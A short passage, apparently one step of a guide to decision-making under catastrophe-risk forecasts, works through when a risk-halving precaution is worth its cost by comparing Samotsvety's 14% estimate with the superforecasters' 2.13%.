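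6. **Name the decision.** Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe. If it costs 0.5% of what a catastrophe would destroy, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, and both groups' estimates are higher than that. If it costs 2.5%, it is worth taking only when the risk is above 5%. Samotsvety's 14% would then justify it, the superforecasters' 2.13% would not, and the choice of weights could change the answer. A reader in that position should go back to the first step and check that the outcome in the forecasts is the one the precaution would prevent.
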